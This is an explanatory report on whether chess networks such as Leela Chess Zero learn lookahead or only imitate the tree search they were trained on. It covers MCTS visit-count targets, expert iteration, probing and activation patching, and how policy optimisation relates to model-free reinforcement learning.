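# Chess networks trained on search results as evidence for learned lookahead

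## The question and the background it needs

AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero are chess programs that pair a neural network with a search program. DeepMind published AlphaZero in 2017, and Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is an open-source engine with the same design. In both, the search program plays out possible continuations of a position, and the network learns to predict which moves the search will favour. Researchers have since found traces of future moves inside such networks, along with concepts that human players use. It is less clear whether those traces are evidence that learning by trial and error leads networks to model their environment and look ahead, or whether a search program did the looking ahead and the network only learned to predict its results.

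One position is enough to show the difficulty. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, use a puzzle in which White has a single winning move: knight to g6, where a pawn can take it. Black has no other reply. The capture opens the h-file, White's rook swings across from d4 to h4, and that is checkmate. Leela's network picks the knight sacrifice in one forward pass, meaning one run of calculation from input to output, with only the current board to go on and no program playing out moves alongside. In puzzles of this kind its activations, the intermediate numbers that each layer hands to the next, also reveal the rook move two plies later. (A ply is one move by one player. The literature on these networks counts in plies, so the rook's mate is the "third move".)

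Jenner and colleagues mention in an appendix that this network learned from the records of tree searches guided by an earlier network, so we can't simply conclude that it worked out for itself how to look ahead. When a sacrifice of this sort works, a search can try the sacrifice, the capture and the mate before the training example is recorded, and the example then includes what the search found.

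AlphaZero always learns from played games and search results together, so the outcome alone cannot separate their effects. Statisticians call this a confound, a second possible cause that accompanies the one under study. For example, if every patient who takes a new drug also gets better food, their recovery is weak evidence for the drug.

### What the network learns from

In *Learning to Play*, Plaat (2026) traces the standard design of a chess program to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. A search function plays out continuations, much as a human player does mentally, and an evaluation function scores the resulting positions. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had this design. The classical search method, minimax, aims to cover every move, because a harmless-looking one may hide a deep attack. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), introduced in 2006, instead samples continuations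 and deliberately leaves some moves out.

AlphaZero keeps the search but replaces the handwritten evaluation with a neural network. The network has two outputs, called heads, which share a body of layers. The policy head, or policy network, gives a probability for each legal move in a position, and the value head predicts the result of the game. The Leela network in the knight puzzle has the same two heads on a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. It has a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, just as a language model has one for each fragment of text. This makes the network's internals much easier to study.

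*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for every move it played during training. Each simulation follows a path down the tree of possible continuations. Selection favours moves with a high probability from the policy head and a good average value so far, with a bonus for moves that earlier simulations seldom tried. When the simulation reaches a new position, the value head scores it, and the score counts towards the average value of every move on the path. Good moves therefore get more visits. If 600 of the 800 simulations begin with knight to g6, that move's share is 75%. The policy head learns to predict these shares, which are called the search target. Training one system to reproduce another's outputs is called distillation.

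The positions come from self-play. AlphaZero starts with random weights and plays both sides, choosing each move by search. The result of each game trains the value head, each move's share of the search visits trains the policy head, and the updated network guides the next searches. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes the same arrangement for Leela. The network that Jenner and colleagues examined is a slightly purer case of distillation, because it learned from a predecessor's searches rather than its own.

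### Model-free and model-based learning

Reinforcement learning is learning to act from rewards. In chess, the state is the position, the action is a move, and the reward is the result of the game. Reinforcement learning methods differ in whether the learner also has a model, which *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Moerland, Broekens and colleagues, 2020) defines as reversible access to the way the environment behaves. A program with a model can try an action, go back to the same state and try another, while a program without one has to continue from wherever each action leads, like a person who learns chess only by playing whole games and never takes back a move or analyses a position.

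Moerland and colleagues define model-based reinforcement learning as learning that uses a model and also stores a global solution, which is a policy or value function that covers all states. Pure planning works out an answer for the present state and then discards it. AlphaZero uses a model and stores a global solution, and they class it as model-based learning with a known model. AlphaZero did not have to learn the model because Silver and colleagues list perfect knowledge of the rules among the things they supplied. The search uses those rules to generate the position after each move, to recognise the end of a game and to score it.

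AlphaZero as a whole is not a model-free learner, but its network alone is easier to mistake for one, because after training it can run without search or a simulator. Some knowledge of the rules is still built in around the network: the input includes castling rights, Leela's encoding of each square lists the squares that some type of piece could reach from there in one move, and the program removes illegal moves from the output. But no outside program generates the positions that would follow a move. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025), which studies an agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, describes model-free agents as those that lack an explicit world model. Judged only by its play without search, Leela's network might also seem to fit that description, but its training targets came from a simulator with the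 exact rules of chess. When the question is what trial and error can produce, the definition of model-free learning has to cover training as well. A model-free learner in this sense learns from the states, actions and rewards it has experienced, and no simulator or transition model is used to plan or to make its training targets.

### Lookahead, internal search and pattern recognition

The simplest way for a network to arrive at knight to g6 is pattern recognition, which means choosing a move from learned features of the present position without working through the positions that would follow. A commenter on Jenner's online post about the paper (both are titled *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*) gave an example. The knight move tends to be good when the black king is on h8, a white queen or bishop covers g8, and a rook or queen can get to the h-file. It fails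 if Black has a bishop on d2 that can move to h6 and block the check, or a knight on g2 that guards h4. With enough examples, a network could learn many such conditions and play the sacrifice at the right moments without looking ahead.

Lookahead means computing information about future moves along at least one line of play and using it to choose the current move. Jenner gave much the same working definition in an interview with Filan (2024), *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, and conceded that it is broad. The definition covers both a network that works back from a desirable checkmate to a move that prepares it and one that starts from candidate moves and judges each by its follow-ups.

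Internal search is a stronger property than lookahead, because the network itself must compare several future lines, without an outside program such as MCTS. Jenner's post describes an intermediate case. A network might follow one promising line, judge it bad, and fall back on a safe move by rule of thumb. That would be lookahead, but arguably not search, because the network never compared lines. Work on Sokoban more often uses the word "planning", for which Bush and colleagues set three conditions: the agent forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence.

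Jenner and the commenter disagreed about how sharp the border is between lookahead and pattern recognition. Jenner described a continuum. A mechanism might work only for these exact squares, or also for the mirror image of the position, or for any rook mate along the h-file, or for rook mates anywhere, and at some point it starts to look like a general algorithm. The commenter cared about unfamiliar combinations. If no training game had contained a bishop dropping back to h6, a network should still detect that the mate fails if it follows the line, but not if it relies on stored patterns. Jenner replied that this kind of generalisation also comes in degrees. That is fair, but the commenter's criterion has the advantage of being testable.

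One could also judge whether a network plans by its behaviour alone, regardless of mechanism. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) took this approach in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*. They asked whether a definition of planning should exclude a deep network that had learned from examples to emulate a planner almost perfectly. For their purposes, perhaps it should not. But the chess networks discussed here are very nearly that kind of network, and a purely behavioural test would count them as planning without showing where their ability came from.

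"World model" is the loosest of these terms. The survey *World Models* (2026) defines it as an internal predictive model of how an environment evolves and how that depends on an agent's actions. This report needs a similar sense, which is internal information about how actions change the environment, in a form that can be used for prediction. In the puzzle, a fragment of a world model would be the information that a pawn capturing on g6 leaves the h-file open. Lookahead along that line seems to need at least this information. But having a world model does not imply lookahead, since a network could encode how every piece moves and still choose its own move by pattern.

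Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) use a weaker definition in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* They require only that some simple function recover the state of the world from the activations, and they leave the effects of actions to later work. Leela would meet this requirement far too easily, because its input is the board. To rule out cases like this, they also require that no equally simple function recover the same state from the input, and they add a corresponding condition on the output. The output condition is important for Leela because the network is trained to predict the result of a search.

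### Probes and activation patching

Two techniques supply most of the evidence. A probe is a small classifier that learns to read some quantity from a network's activations. To probe for the third move, a researcher runs the network on thousands of puzzles, stores the activations from one layer, and labels each puzzle with the square where the third move lands (h4 for the knight puzzle). A linear probe then learns one list of weights, $w_k$, for each square $k$. Given a list of activations $g$, its score for that square is

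$$l_k = w_k^\top g,$$

and the square with the highest score is its prediction. The researcher tests it on puzzles that it has not met before.

A successful probe shows that a simple classifier can extract the information from the activations, but not that the network uses it. For instance, a probe might learn to detect whether White has castled in a position where castling has no bearing on the knight sacrifice. Li and colleagues raise the general possibility that the activations divide into two parts, with the world model in one, while the later layers use only the other. The probe might also compute the information itself, because activations are long lists of numbers and a classifier with that much material can often find something. The usual check is to train the same probe on a network with random weights, or on the raw input, and see how much worse it does. This helps rule out the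 possibility that the probe is doing the computation, but it doesn't show whether the network uses the information. Jenner told Filan that a probing result alone would have been suggestive but hard to interpret.

Testing whether a network uses information requires interfering with that information. Activation patching replaces part of a network's activations with those from another input and measures how the output changes. In the knight puzzle, the original board is the "clean" input, and the "corrupted" input adds a black knight on g2 so that the rook can no longer safely mate on h4. An experimenter runs the network on both boards and stores the activations. They then run it on the clean board again, replace the activations for h4 at one layer with those from the corrupted run, and let the calculation continue. If the probability of knight to g6 drops sharply, the output depended on something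 stored at h4 in that layer. If the same replacement at a3 changes nothing, the effect depends on which square is patched.

Researchers usually report the effect as a drop in log odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct move. A fall from 50% to 12% is a drop of about 2. If the corrupted board differs from the original in many ways, patching almost anything will disturb the output, so the corruption should be a small change to the board that changes the best move. Ablation is a cruder version of patching that sets the chosen activations to zero.

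Patching can miss effects that many components share, as Cruz (2025) points out in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*. It also doesn't fully answer the commenter's objection, because a network that recognises the sacrifice as a pattern still has to check whether h4 is available, so damage at h4 would hurt that network too. Experimenters have to show more specifically what the activations at h4 hold and where that information goes.

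Neither technique reveals why training produced the mechanism it finds. The confound therefore applies here too, because the findings might support two different claims. The claim about training pressure is that a given kind of training, such as learning by trial and error, tends to produce world models or lookahead. The claim about competence is that any system that performs well enough must contain a world model, whatever process made it. *General agents contain world models* (2025) offers a formal version of this second claim.

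## How search results become training targets

The training data limits what a network can learn from a search. AlphaZero's 800 simulations are reduced to one number per legal move, and anything else the search found can affect the network only through those numbers and the result of the game.

### Inside one search

The search starts from the current position, the root of its tree. The policy head's probabilities for the moves there serve as the priors. Each simulation walks down the tree, and in every position on the way it takes the move $a$ with the highest score

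$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n(a)}.$$

$P(a)$ is the move's prior, $n(a)$ is its visit count (the number of simulations that have already taken it), $N$ is the total for all moves in that position, and $c$ is a constant. $Q(a)$ is the average value of the simulations that went through the move, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, as seen by the player whose turn it is. The second term is a bonus for exploration. It falls each time the search visits the move and creeps up while the search visits other moves, so a neglected move gets a turn eventually if the search runs for long enough, and sooner if its prior is high. A move with no visits has no average yet. AlphaZero counts it as 0, the value of a draw, while Leela starts from the average for the whole position and subtracts a penalty, according to Lc0's *Alphazero Primer*. (Lc0 is short for Leela Chess Zero.)

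When the walk reaches a new position, the search adds it to the tree and stores the priors for its moves, and the value head scores it. If the game is over at that point, the rules supply the value instead. Then comes the backup, in which the search carries the value up the path to the root. Frankston and Howard (2026), in *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies*, give the bookkeeping in pseudocode. Each move on the path gains a visit, and its average shifts towards the new value $v$:

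$$Q \leftarrow Q + \frac{v - Q}{n}.$$

The sign of $v$ flips from one ply to the next, because a good result for White is a bad one for Black.

The knight puzzle shows what this does to a sacrifice. The first simulation that tries knight to g6 ends right after the knight move, and the value head might return −0.3, since a pawn can take the knight. The next one goes a ply further, to the position after the capture, and might return −0.4. The third reaches rook to h4. The rules score checkmate as a win, so this simulation returns 1, and the average for the knight move climbs from −0.35 to 0.1. If every later visit follows the same line, the average stands at about 0.8 after 13 visits. The value head never had to see the mate coming. (The two negative values here are invented, but the arithmetic is that of the algorithm.)

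### From visit counts to an update

After the last simulation, the visit shares at the root become the search target, and AlphaZero samples its move from the same shares. When the game ends, the program attaches the result to every position in it, which completes the training examples.

Silver and colleagues train both heads with a single loss,

$$\ell = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi(a)\ln p(a),$$

plus a small penalty on large weights. Here $z$ is the result of the game (−1, 0 or 1), $v$ is the value head's prediction, $\pi(a)$ is a move's share of the visits, and $p(a)$ is the probability that the policy head gives it. The sum over moves is the cross-entropy, which is smallest when the policy head reproduces the visit shares exactly.

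The size of the correction is easy to state. Before the policy head outputs probabilities it computes a raw score for each move, called a logit, and the cross-entropy pushes the logit of move $a$ up or down by

$$\pi(a) - p(a).$$

If the search gave a move 75% of its visits and the network gave it 10%, the push is 0.65. Every legal move gets a correction of this kind from every training example, including the moves that nobody played. AlphaZero's training ran for 700,000 steps with 4,096 positions in each, or nearly three billion corrections of whole move distributions. The updated weights went straight back into self-play. (AlphaGo Zero, its predecessor, had let a new network generate games only after it beat the previous best by a set margin.)

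The value head gets much less training information from each game than the policy head does. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2020) describes the game result as one noisy label per game. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) reports that a Leela self-play game contains roughly 200 positions, so one game can yield up to 200 different search targets for the policy head but only one result for the value head. The result also depends on search, though less directly. Both players chose their moves by searching, so the value head learns how a position turns out between two searching players, which may differ from how it would turn out if the network played both sides without search.

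### What the target leaves out

For each position, the policy head's target is a single distribution over the legal moves. It does not include the search tree, with its lines, the positions where they ended, and the average value of each move. In the knight puzzle, hundreds of simulations may have ended with the rook on h4, but the target contains only the resulting large share for knight to g6. The target could have been the same if the sacrifice had worked for a different reason.

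Later positions from the same game also enter the training data. If White plays the sacrifice and Black captures, the new position gets its own search, and the target for that position will favour rook to h4. But it is a separate example, and nothing in the loss connects it with the earlier one. The network is trained on what to play in each position, which does not determine whether it works out the later move while choosing the earlier one.

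The visit shares also contain artifacts of the search procedure. Frankston and Howard give the example of two slot machines that pay out 60% and 40% of the time. The search never stops trying the worse machine, whose share of the visits shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$. A share of 7% therefore doesn't mean that the move has a 7% chance of being best. AlphaZero deliberately adds to these artifacts by mixing random noise into the root priors, so that the search will try moves the network neglects. Wu considered this enough of a problem that KataGo, a Go program trained by much the same method, subtracts from the target any visits that the search would not have made without forced exploration.

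### Expert iteration and the training of T82

Training a network on the output of a search that the network itself guides goes back to expert iteration, which Thomas Anthony, Zheng Tian and David Barber described in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017), a paper that Silver and colleagues cite. The search is an "expert" that produces training targets for the network, its "apprentice", and a better apprentice improves the next round of search. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes Leela's loop in almost the same terms, as a model that keeps producing stronger, search-assisted versions of itself and distilling their play back into its own weights.

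Jenner and colleagues, and later Sandmann and colleagues, examined a Leela network that learned from its predecessor's searches rather than in this loop. The network, T82-768x15x24h, has activations of width 768, 15 layers and 24 attention heads per layer, and it was the strongest officially supported Leela network when Jenner's project began. Jenner and colleagues describe its training as supervised learning and consider the objective similar to AlphaZero's, since AlphaZero's heads also learn to match search output. Before their experiments, they fine-tuned the network to work without the past positions that Leela normally receives along with the current board.

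T82's training objective may be similar to AlphaZero's, but its training history involves less trial and error. In AlphaZero's loop, the network's own priors guide the search, so they partly determine which moves are tried. T82 had no such influence because it learned from games it did not play.

This is common practice among Leela's developers. Haque (2021) describes two families of Leela networks, one trained by self-play and another trained on the first family's game records. The second family is stronger, so it is the one used in tournaments. For a more recent network, Leela-CF, Monroe and colleagues took games from a self-play run of April 2024 that had searched 600 positions per move, and they kept only games from after the run's strength had levelled off. Skipping self-play saves most of the computation, because generating games takes far more than any other part of the process. Leela-CF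 is stronger than the network that produced its data, which is possible because its teacher was that network plus a search. Early experiments by the same group also found that students reached nearly identical strength whether a convolutional network or a transformer had guided the teacher's search. Monroe and colleagues conclude that the strength of the search-assisted teacher matters far more than which network guides the search. They studied later networks than T82, but the training method is the same.

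### Targets for future moves

Some programs trained like AlphaZero do learn to predict future moves directly. KataGo has an additional policy output that predicts the opponent's reply. This output is trained on the search distribution recorded on the following turn, with a cross-entropy loss weighted 0.15. Wu added it to make the network generalise better and found a modest but clear benefit. KataGo never uses it to choose a move. The idea came from Darkforest, an earlier Go program by Facebook. In chess, *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a system with a "next-policy" loss, also weighted 0.15, and a second extra loss for predicting the number of moves remaining. Hernandez, Baier and Kaisers extend expert iteration with a head that predicts the opponent's policy, hoping to improve the features the apprentice learns.

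If T82 had learned from a target like KataGo's, the evidence of lookahead would have to be interpreted differently. A network trained to output the opponent's reply has to represent that reply somewhere, so the reply would appear in its activations because it was part of the training target.

The available descriptions suggest, but don't prove, that T82 had no such target. Jenner and colleagues describe only the policy and value heads. Sandmann and colleagues describe the same two heads and give the standard target for each. But developers can remove an auxiliary head after training, so a description of the finished network may omit a target used to train it. Monroe and Chalmers, who call the network in Jenner's study an older iteration of their own transformers, give the fullest published list of losses from Leela's developers. The list covers two later networks, CF-6M and CF-240M, and includes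 no target for the opponent's move or any other future move.

It does contain several extra targets that come from the search or from later in the game. One is a "soft" version of the visit shares, flattened so that moves with few visits count for more. Another is the search's estimate of the position's value, which AlphaZero's loss leaves out. A third, the short-term value target, is a moving average of the value estimates from later positions in the game, with an expected depth of six. A network can predict this average better if it detects that something is about to happen, such as a mate in two, but the target is a value and does not identify the moves.

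It is unclear which training targets BT4, a later and stronger Leela network that other researchers have studied, learned from. Lc0's *Transformer Progress* (2024) gives BT4's size and architecture but not its losses, and Lc0's version 0.31 release notes mention a "multihead network architecture" in BT3 and BT4 but don't list the heads. Leela-CF has BT4's dimensions and only the two standard heads, but its training data date from April 2024, two months after BT4 appeared, so it doesn't show which targets BT4 used.

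Even a target like KataGo's would explain only part of what Jenner and colleagues found. It covers the second ply, which in the knight puzzle is the pawn's capture on g6. Their main result concerns the third ply, the rook's move to h4, and none of the targets described here requires the network to predict that move.

### Search as policy optimisation

*Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (Grill et al., 2020) showed that the visit shares, though produced by a hand-written rule, approximate the solution to a well-defined problem, and that this problem closely resembles one that model-free methods solve.

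Let $q(a)$ be the search's value for each move and $P$ the priors. Suppose we want a new policy $y$ that favours moves with high values but doesn't stray too far from the priors. One way to write this down is to choose the $y$ that maximises

$$\sum_a q(a)\,y(a) \;-\; \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(P, y), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(P,y) = \sum_a P(a)\ln\frac{P(a)}{y(a)}.$$

The first part is the expected value of playing according to $y$. The second is a penalty, zero when $y$ equals the priors and larger as the two diverge, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. In AlphaZero's search the weight works out as

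$$\lambda = \frac{c\,\sqrt{N}}{|A| + N},$$

where $|A|$ is the number of legal moves. It shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$, so a longer search relies more on its values and less on the priors. Grill and colleagues prove that each time the selection rule picks a move, it picks the one whose next visit would raise this objective fastest. The visit shares therefore climb towards the maximum, although the designers of the rule had no such objective in mind.

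The maximum itself has a simple form:

$$\bar{y}(a) = \frac{\lambda\,P(a)}{\alpha - q(a)},$$

with $\alpha$ set so that the probabilities add up to 1. Frankston and Howard explain where this comes from. The search always visits the move with the highest score, and each visit lowers that move's bonus, so over time the scores of all the moves draw level. Written in terms of visit shares, a move's score is approximately $q(a) + \lambda P(a)/y(a)$. If every score equals the same number $\alpha$, solving for $y(a)$ gives the formula.

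How close do the actual visit shares come? If the solution $\bar{y}$ stays constant during the search, then according to Grill and colleagues no move's share differs from it by more than

$$\frac{|A| - 1}{|A| + N}.$$

(They count one extra visit for every move, to avoid dividing by zero.) With 20 legal moves and 800 simulations, this is about 0.02. But the condition is strong, because in a real search the values keep changing as the tree grows, and $\bar{y}$ changes with them. Grill and colleagues replaced the visit shares with the exact solution and found that the modified AlphaZero did reliably better, especially with few simulations. Frankston and Howard used the same formula throughout a faster kind of search, and their networks for Connect-4, Dots-and-Boxes and Othello matched conventionally trained ones in about a third of the training time. Their search also distributes its simulations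 differently, so the speed-up can't be attributed to the formula alone. Still, networks evidently learn at least as well from the formula as from the counts, which gives some reason to think the formula captures what matters in the counts.

This closely resembles model-free learning, where several methods improve a policy by repeatedly maximising expected value minus a penalty for departing from the current policy. Grill and colleagues mainly compare AlphaZero with one of these methods, MPO. MPO measures the departure in the opposite direction from AlphaZero, with $\mathrm{KL}(y, P)$, and its solution is proportional to $P(a)\,e^{q(a)/\lambda}$, which is slightly more concentrated than AlphaZero's. Ordinary policy gradient methods take only a single small step towards such a solution.

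AlphaZero's search, then, is distinguished by where it gets $q$, while its rule for turning values into a better policy is fairly ordinary. AlphaZero gets $q$ from its simulator before it commits to a move, whereas a model-free learner, such as the Sokoban agents that learn without search, has to estimate $q$ from games it has actually played.

### A position with three moves

Small numbers make the difference concrete. Suppose a position has three legal moves. The network's priors are 0.70 for A, 0.05 for B and 0.25 for C, and the search values are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.0. B is the surprising good move, like the knight sacrifice. With $c = 2$ and 800 visits, $\lambda$ is about 0.070, and the probabilities add up to 1 when $\alpha$ is about 0.804. The table gives the resulting target and the push on each move's logit. The last column has the average push from a basic policy gradient method that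 uses the same values, which is

$$p(a)\,\bigl(q(a) - \bar{q}\bigr),$$

where $\bar{q} = 0.11$ is the value of the position under the current policy.

| Move | Prior | Value | Search target | Push from the search target | Average policy-gradient push |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.70 | 0.1 | 0.07 | −0.63 | −0.007 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.91 | +0.86 | +0.035 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.0 | 0.02 | −0.23 | −0.028 |

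The search target pushes B's logit about 25 times as hard. The policy gradient is weak here because it multiplies the advantage of a move by the probability of playing it, and the network hardly ever plays B. Learning from a search target doesn't have this brake. (It also doesn't guarantee that the network ends up where the target points: Sandmann and colleagues found puzzles that the network fails although its target would favour the solution.)

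The factor of 25 in the table mostly reflects the choice of update rule, and search contributes the number 0.8. Given the same values, MPO's formula would put more than 99% of the probability on B and push at least as hard as AlphaZero's target does.

A model-free learner has to get that number from experience. It plays B with probability 0.05, or about once in every 20 visits to the position, and chess positions outside the opening seldom recur, so it depends on meeting similar positions and generalising from them. When it plays B, it observes only how that one game ends. This is a particular problem for sacrifices, because a network that plays knight to g6 and then misses rook to h4 is a knight down and will probably lose, and the loss counts against the knight move. To learn that the sacrifice is good, the learner must already play the follow-up fairly reliably.

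Game results are also an imprecise signal, because a win gives equal credit to every move the winner played. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang*, a set of study notes on an interview, describes an informal Go experiment in which search chose the moves but the network imitated only the moves from games it had won. Its results levelled off at about 50% against KataGo. One anecdote is weak evidence, but the comparison is the right one, because search was used during play and only the visit shares were missing from training.

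With a simulator, the learner tries B much sooner. If an unvisited move has a value of 0 and ties go to the higher prior, the selection rule picks A or C for the first 22 simulations and B on the 23rd. The model-free learner needs about as many attempts, but the search makes all of them from a single position, before any move is played. By the end of the search, A, B and C have roughly 55, 728 and 17 visits.

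The prior still matters. If the network had given B a prior below about 0.3%, the 800 simulations in this example would not have reached B, and its share would be zero however good the move was. Grill and colleagues list this as one weakness of visit counts, since the target can improve only for moves that the search has tried. The noise at the root is meant to make the search try some of the moves it would otherwise miss.

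This example is simplified because it holds the three values fixed. In a real search, the first visit to B may not reveal its true value. Suppose B behaves like the knight sacrifice described earlier, with −0.3 on the first visit, −0.4 on the second and 1 from then on, while A and C keep their values. After the poor first evaluation, the search doesn't visit B again until about the 123rd simulation. On the third visit, at around the 273rd, it finds the mate, and it uses its remaining simulations on B. The final visit shares for A, B and C are about 0.29, 0.66 and 0.05. B still clearly gets the most visits, but its share is two thirds instead of nine tenths because the search had already used some 270 simulations on the other moves. Grill and colleagues describe the same lag more generally. When a search discovers something late, it needs many more simulations before the visit shares reflect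 it. Wu saw an extreme form of this in informal tests with KataGo, where a good move would get one poor evaluation and then no further visits.

With only 250 simulations, the search would have had the opposite effect. B, the winning move, would have received two visits, or 0.8% of the total, compared with its prior of 5%. Training would then have made the policy head less likely to play it.

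## What could be copied, and which claims that affects

The training loss depends only on how closely a network's move probabilities match the search target, not on how the network computed those probabilities. Signs of lookahead in such a network therefore have three possible explanations.

According to the pattern explanation, the network has learned which features of a position indicate the moves a search tends to favour, and the apparent lookahead comes from checking those features. According to the search-led explanation, the network does look ahead, and it learned to because lookahead helps to predict the search results it was trained on. According to the speed-up explanation, the network also looks ahead, but training on search results only made it learn this faster, and any signal that rewarded good moves would eventually have produced the same mechanism.

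The pattern explanation is about what the network does now, so experiments on the finished network can count for or against it. The search-led and speed-up explanations give the same account of what the network does now but differ on how it would have turned out with different training, so probing or patching Leela's network cannot distinguish them.

### What the explanations predict

| | Pattern | Search-led | Speed-up |
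| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unfamiliar combinations of familiar pieces and moves | The network fails | The network copes if the line is short enough | The network copes if the line is short enough |
| Order of learning | Search finds each new motif first, and the network follows after many examples | The network trails the search at first, then picks up new motifs from few examples | Skills appear in much the same order without search, but later |
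| Equally strong networks trained without search | Similar patterns, and so similar apparent lookahead | Little or no lookahead | The same lookahead |

The commenter under Jenner's post who argued for pattern recognition also proposed a test with unfamiliar positions. They would train a network to predict both the best move and whether the position contains a forced checkmate, removing one tactical motif from the checkmate examples but leaving it in the move examples. The network will still play the mating moves. If it relies on patterns, it should fail to predict the mate, because no training example connected that motif with mate. If it looks ahead, it can follow its own moves to the final position and find the mate there.

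Jenner expected a network to pass this test for a very narrow motif, but was less sure about a broad one, such as all back-rank mates. He also pointed out that the result would depend on how much of the calculation the two predictions share. If both heads use the same underlying layers, the checkmate head can also use whatever those layers learn about the motif from the move examples. Passing the test would therefore be weak evidence of lookahead, weaker than the evidence of patterns that failing it would provide.

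The order in which the search and the network acquire a skill needs similar caution. In AlphaZero's loop, the search consists of the current network plus several hundred simulations, so it will nearly always acquire a skill before the network does. All three explanations allow for that, but the length of the delay can help distinguish them. A network that has only patterns must wait for the search to label many examples of each new sacrifice, whereas a network with a general way of following moves should need few. Measuring the delay requires saved copies of the network from different stages of self-play. T82, the Leela network that Jenner and colleagues studied, is unsuitable because it learned from games that its predecessor had already played.

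Of the three comparisons, only the one with networks trained without search separates the search-led explanation from the speed-up explanation. The networks must be equally strong, since a weaker network might lack lookahead because it is weaker. There must also be no search anywhere in the comparison network's training history. A network that imitates a conventional chess engine's moves doesn't qualify, even though it never runs a search itself, because the engine chose those moves by searching.

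### Why the network could not copy the search itself

Training is very unlikely to have copied the search procedure itself into the network, although the word "distillation" may suggest that it did. The training data contain only the visit shares at the root, and many different procedures could produce nearly the same shares. One is to run 800 simulations. Another is to estimate the value of each move and apply the formula that Grill and colleagues derived, which needs no simulations once the values are known. A third is to match the position against a large stock of patterns. The loss is the same for all of these procedures if their outputs agree.

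Procedures that agree on the training positions can still differ on others, so unfamiliar positions make a better test than ordinary play. Alfred Harwood, who works on the theory of agents, said in an online discussion that two programs may behave identically over a large domain, but that some differences in their structure will show up outside it.

The network's depth is another obstacle. In the basic algorithm, each simulation chooses its path using the visit counts and averages from earlier simulations, so the 500th cannot start before the 499th has finished. Each new position also needs a full run of the network. With a 15-layer network, 800 simulations take up to 12,000 layers of calculation in sequence. T82 has only 15 layers, so it would have to fit more than 50 simulations into each layer to reproduce the search literally.

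This rules out a faithful copy, but not a different and much shallower search. Fifteen layers may be plenty for the three plies of the knight puzzle, and a layer can work on many squares at once. Another commenter on Jenner's post suggested that a network could learn a kind of beam search, which follows several promising lines in parallel. The same commenter was less optimistic about depth, because the gains from extra layers in a different chess transformer seemed to stop at about eight. The commenter suspected that networks of this type have trouble learning deeper lookahead because their layers don't share weights. Such a network has to learn how a rook moves separately in each layer that uses this information, whereas a search program uses the same move generator at every ply.

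So if Leela's network does look ahead, gradient descent produced an algorithm that was not in the training data. In that sense, the network learned lookahead rather than copying it from the search.

### What the targets supplied anyway

An obvious reply is that the network did not need to see the search to benefit from it. Its training targets came from a program that had the exact rules of chess, and they contain information about the consequences of moves that a model-free learner has to gather from experience. With 800 simulations, AlphaZero's search can examine up to 800 new positions before each move, while a model-free player sees only the position its chosen move leads to. Over a game of 200 positions, that is up to 160,000 positions compared with 200.

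This information probably affects which mechanism the network learns. Suppose it has learned the rough rule that knight to g6 is good when the king is on h8 and a rook can reach the h-file. In a training position where a black knight guards h4, the search tries the sacrifice, finds that the mate fails, and gives the move few visits. The network then gets a large correction in the position where its rule fails. A model-free learner would have to play the sacrifice there and lose, and a lost game is a much less precise correction. Search targets therefore penalize unreliable shortcuts more precisely, which should favour lookahead. But they also make it easier to learn the exceptions to a shortcut one by one, and a shortcut with enough learned exceptions can be very reliable. It isn't obvious which effect is stronger.

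There is a good answer to this reply. Whatever the training method, what makes a chess move good is what happens afterwards. If $s_a$ is the position after move $a$, and $V$ is the value of a position for the player to move, perfect play satisfies

$$V(s) = \max_a \bigl(-V(s_a)\bigr)$$

in every position where the game isn't over. This is the form that the Bellman equation, the basic equation of reinforcement learning, takes in chess. A learner with accurate values has values that fit this equation, and it makes no difference whether they came from a simulator or from a million lost games.

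Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, worked out how much a policy must reflect about its environment. They consider an environment with $n$ states and $m$ actions, and an observer who initially regards all possible transition probabilities as equally likely. If the observer learns which policy is optimal for some reward, the policy gives exactly

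$$n \log_2 m$$

bits of information about the environment. The proof is a counting argument. There are $m^n$ ways to assign one action to each state, and by symmetry each of these policies is the best one in an equal share of the possible environments. Learning which policy is best therefore cuts the possibilities by a factor of $m^n$. With three states and two actions there are eight policies, which makes three bits. The result holds for any reward that is not the same in every state, and it doesn't depend on how anyone found the policy.

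Three bits is not much, though, for an environment that takes 12 independent probabilities to describe. Harwood and colleagues also make no claim about how an agent stores the information. A table of the best action for each state would contain all of it.

Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, give an example of what values can leave out. In a maze with a single reward at the exit, the value of a square depends only on its distance from the exit. If two squares are equally far away, the values cannot reveal which of them an action leads to. They prove that for a finite environment without randomness, the values for one generic reward are enough to determine every transition, but this requires that no two states look the same in terms of reward and future value. Perfect chess fails that condition badly, because a position can only be won, drawn or lost,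 and all won positions have the same value. (The expected result between imperfect players takes many values in between, so a trained value head may retain more.)

The answer is right that good play reflects consequences, however the player learned it. But it assumes a player that is already good, so it doesn't establish whether trial and error would have produced one, or what mechanism a player trained that way would use. Several well-known results about internal models rest on the same assumption.

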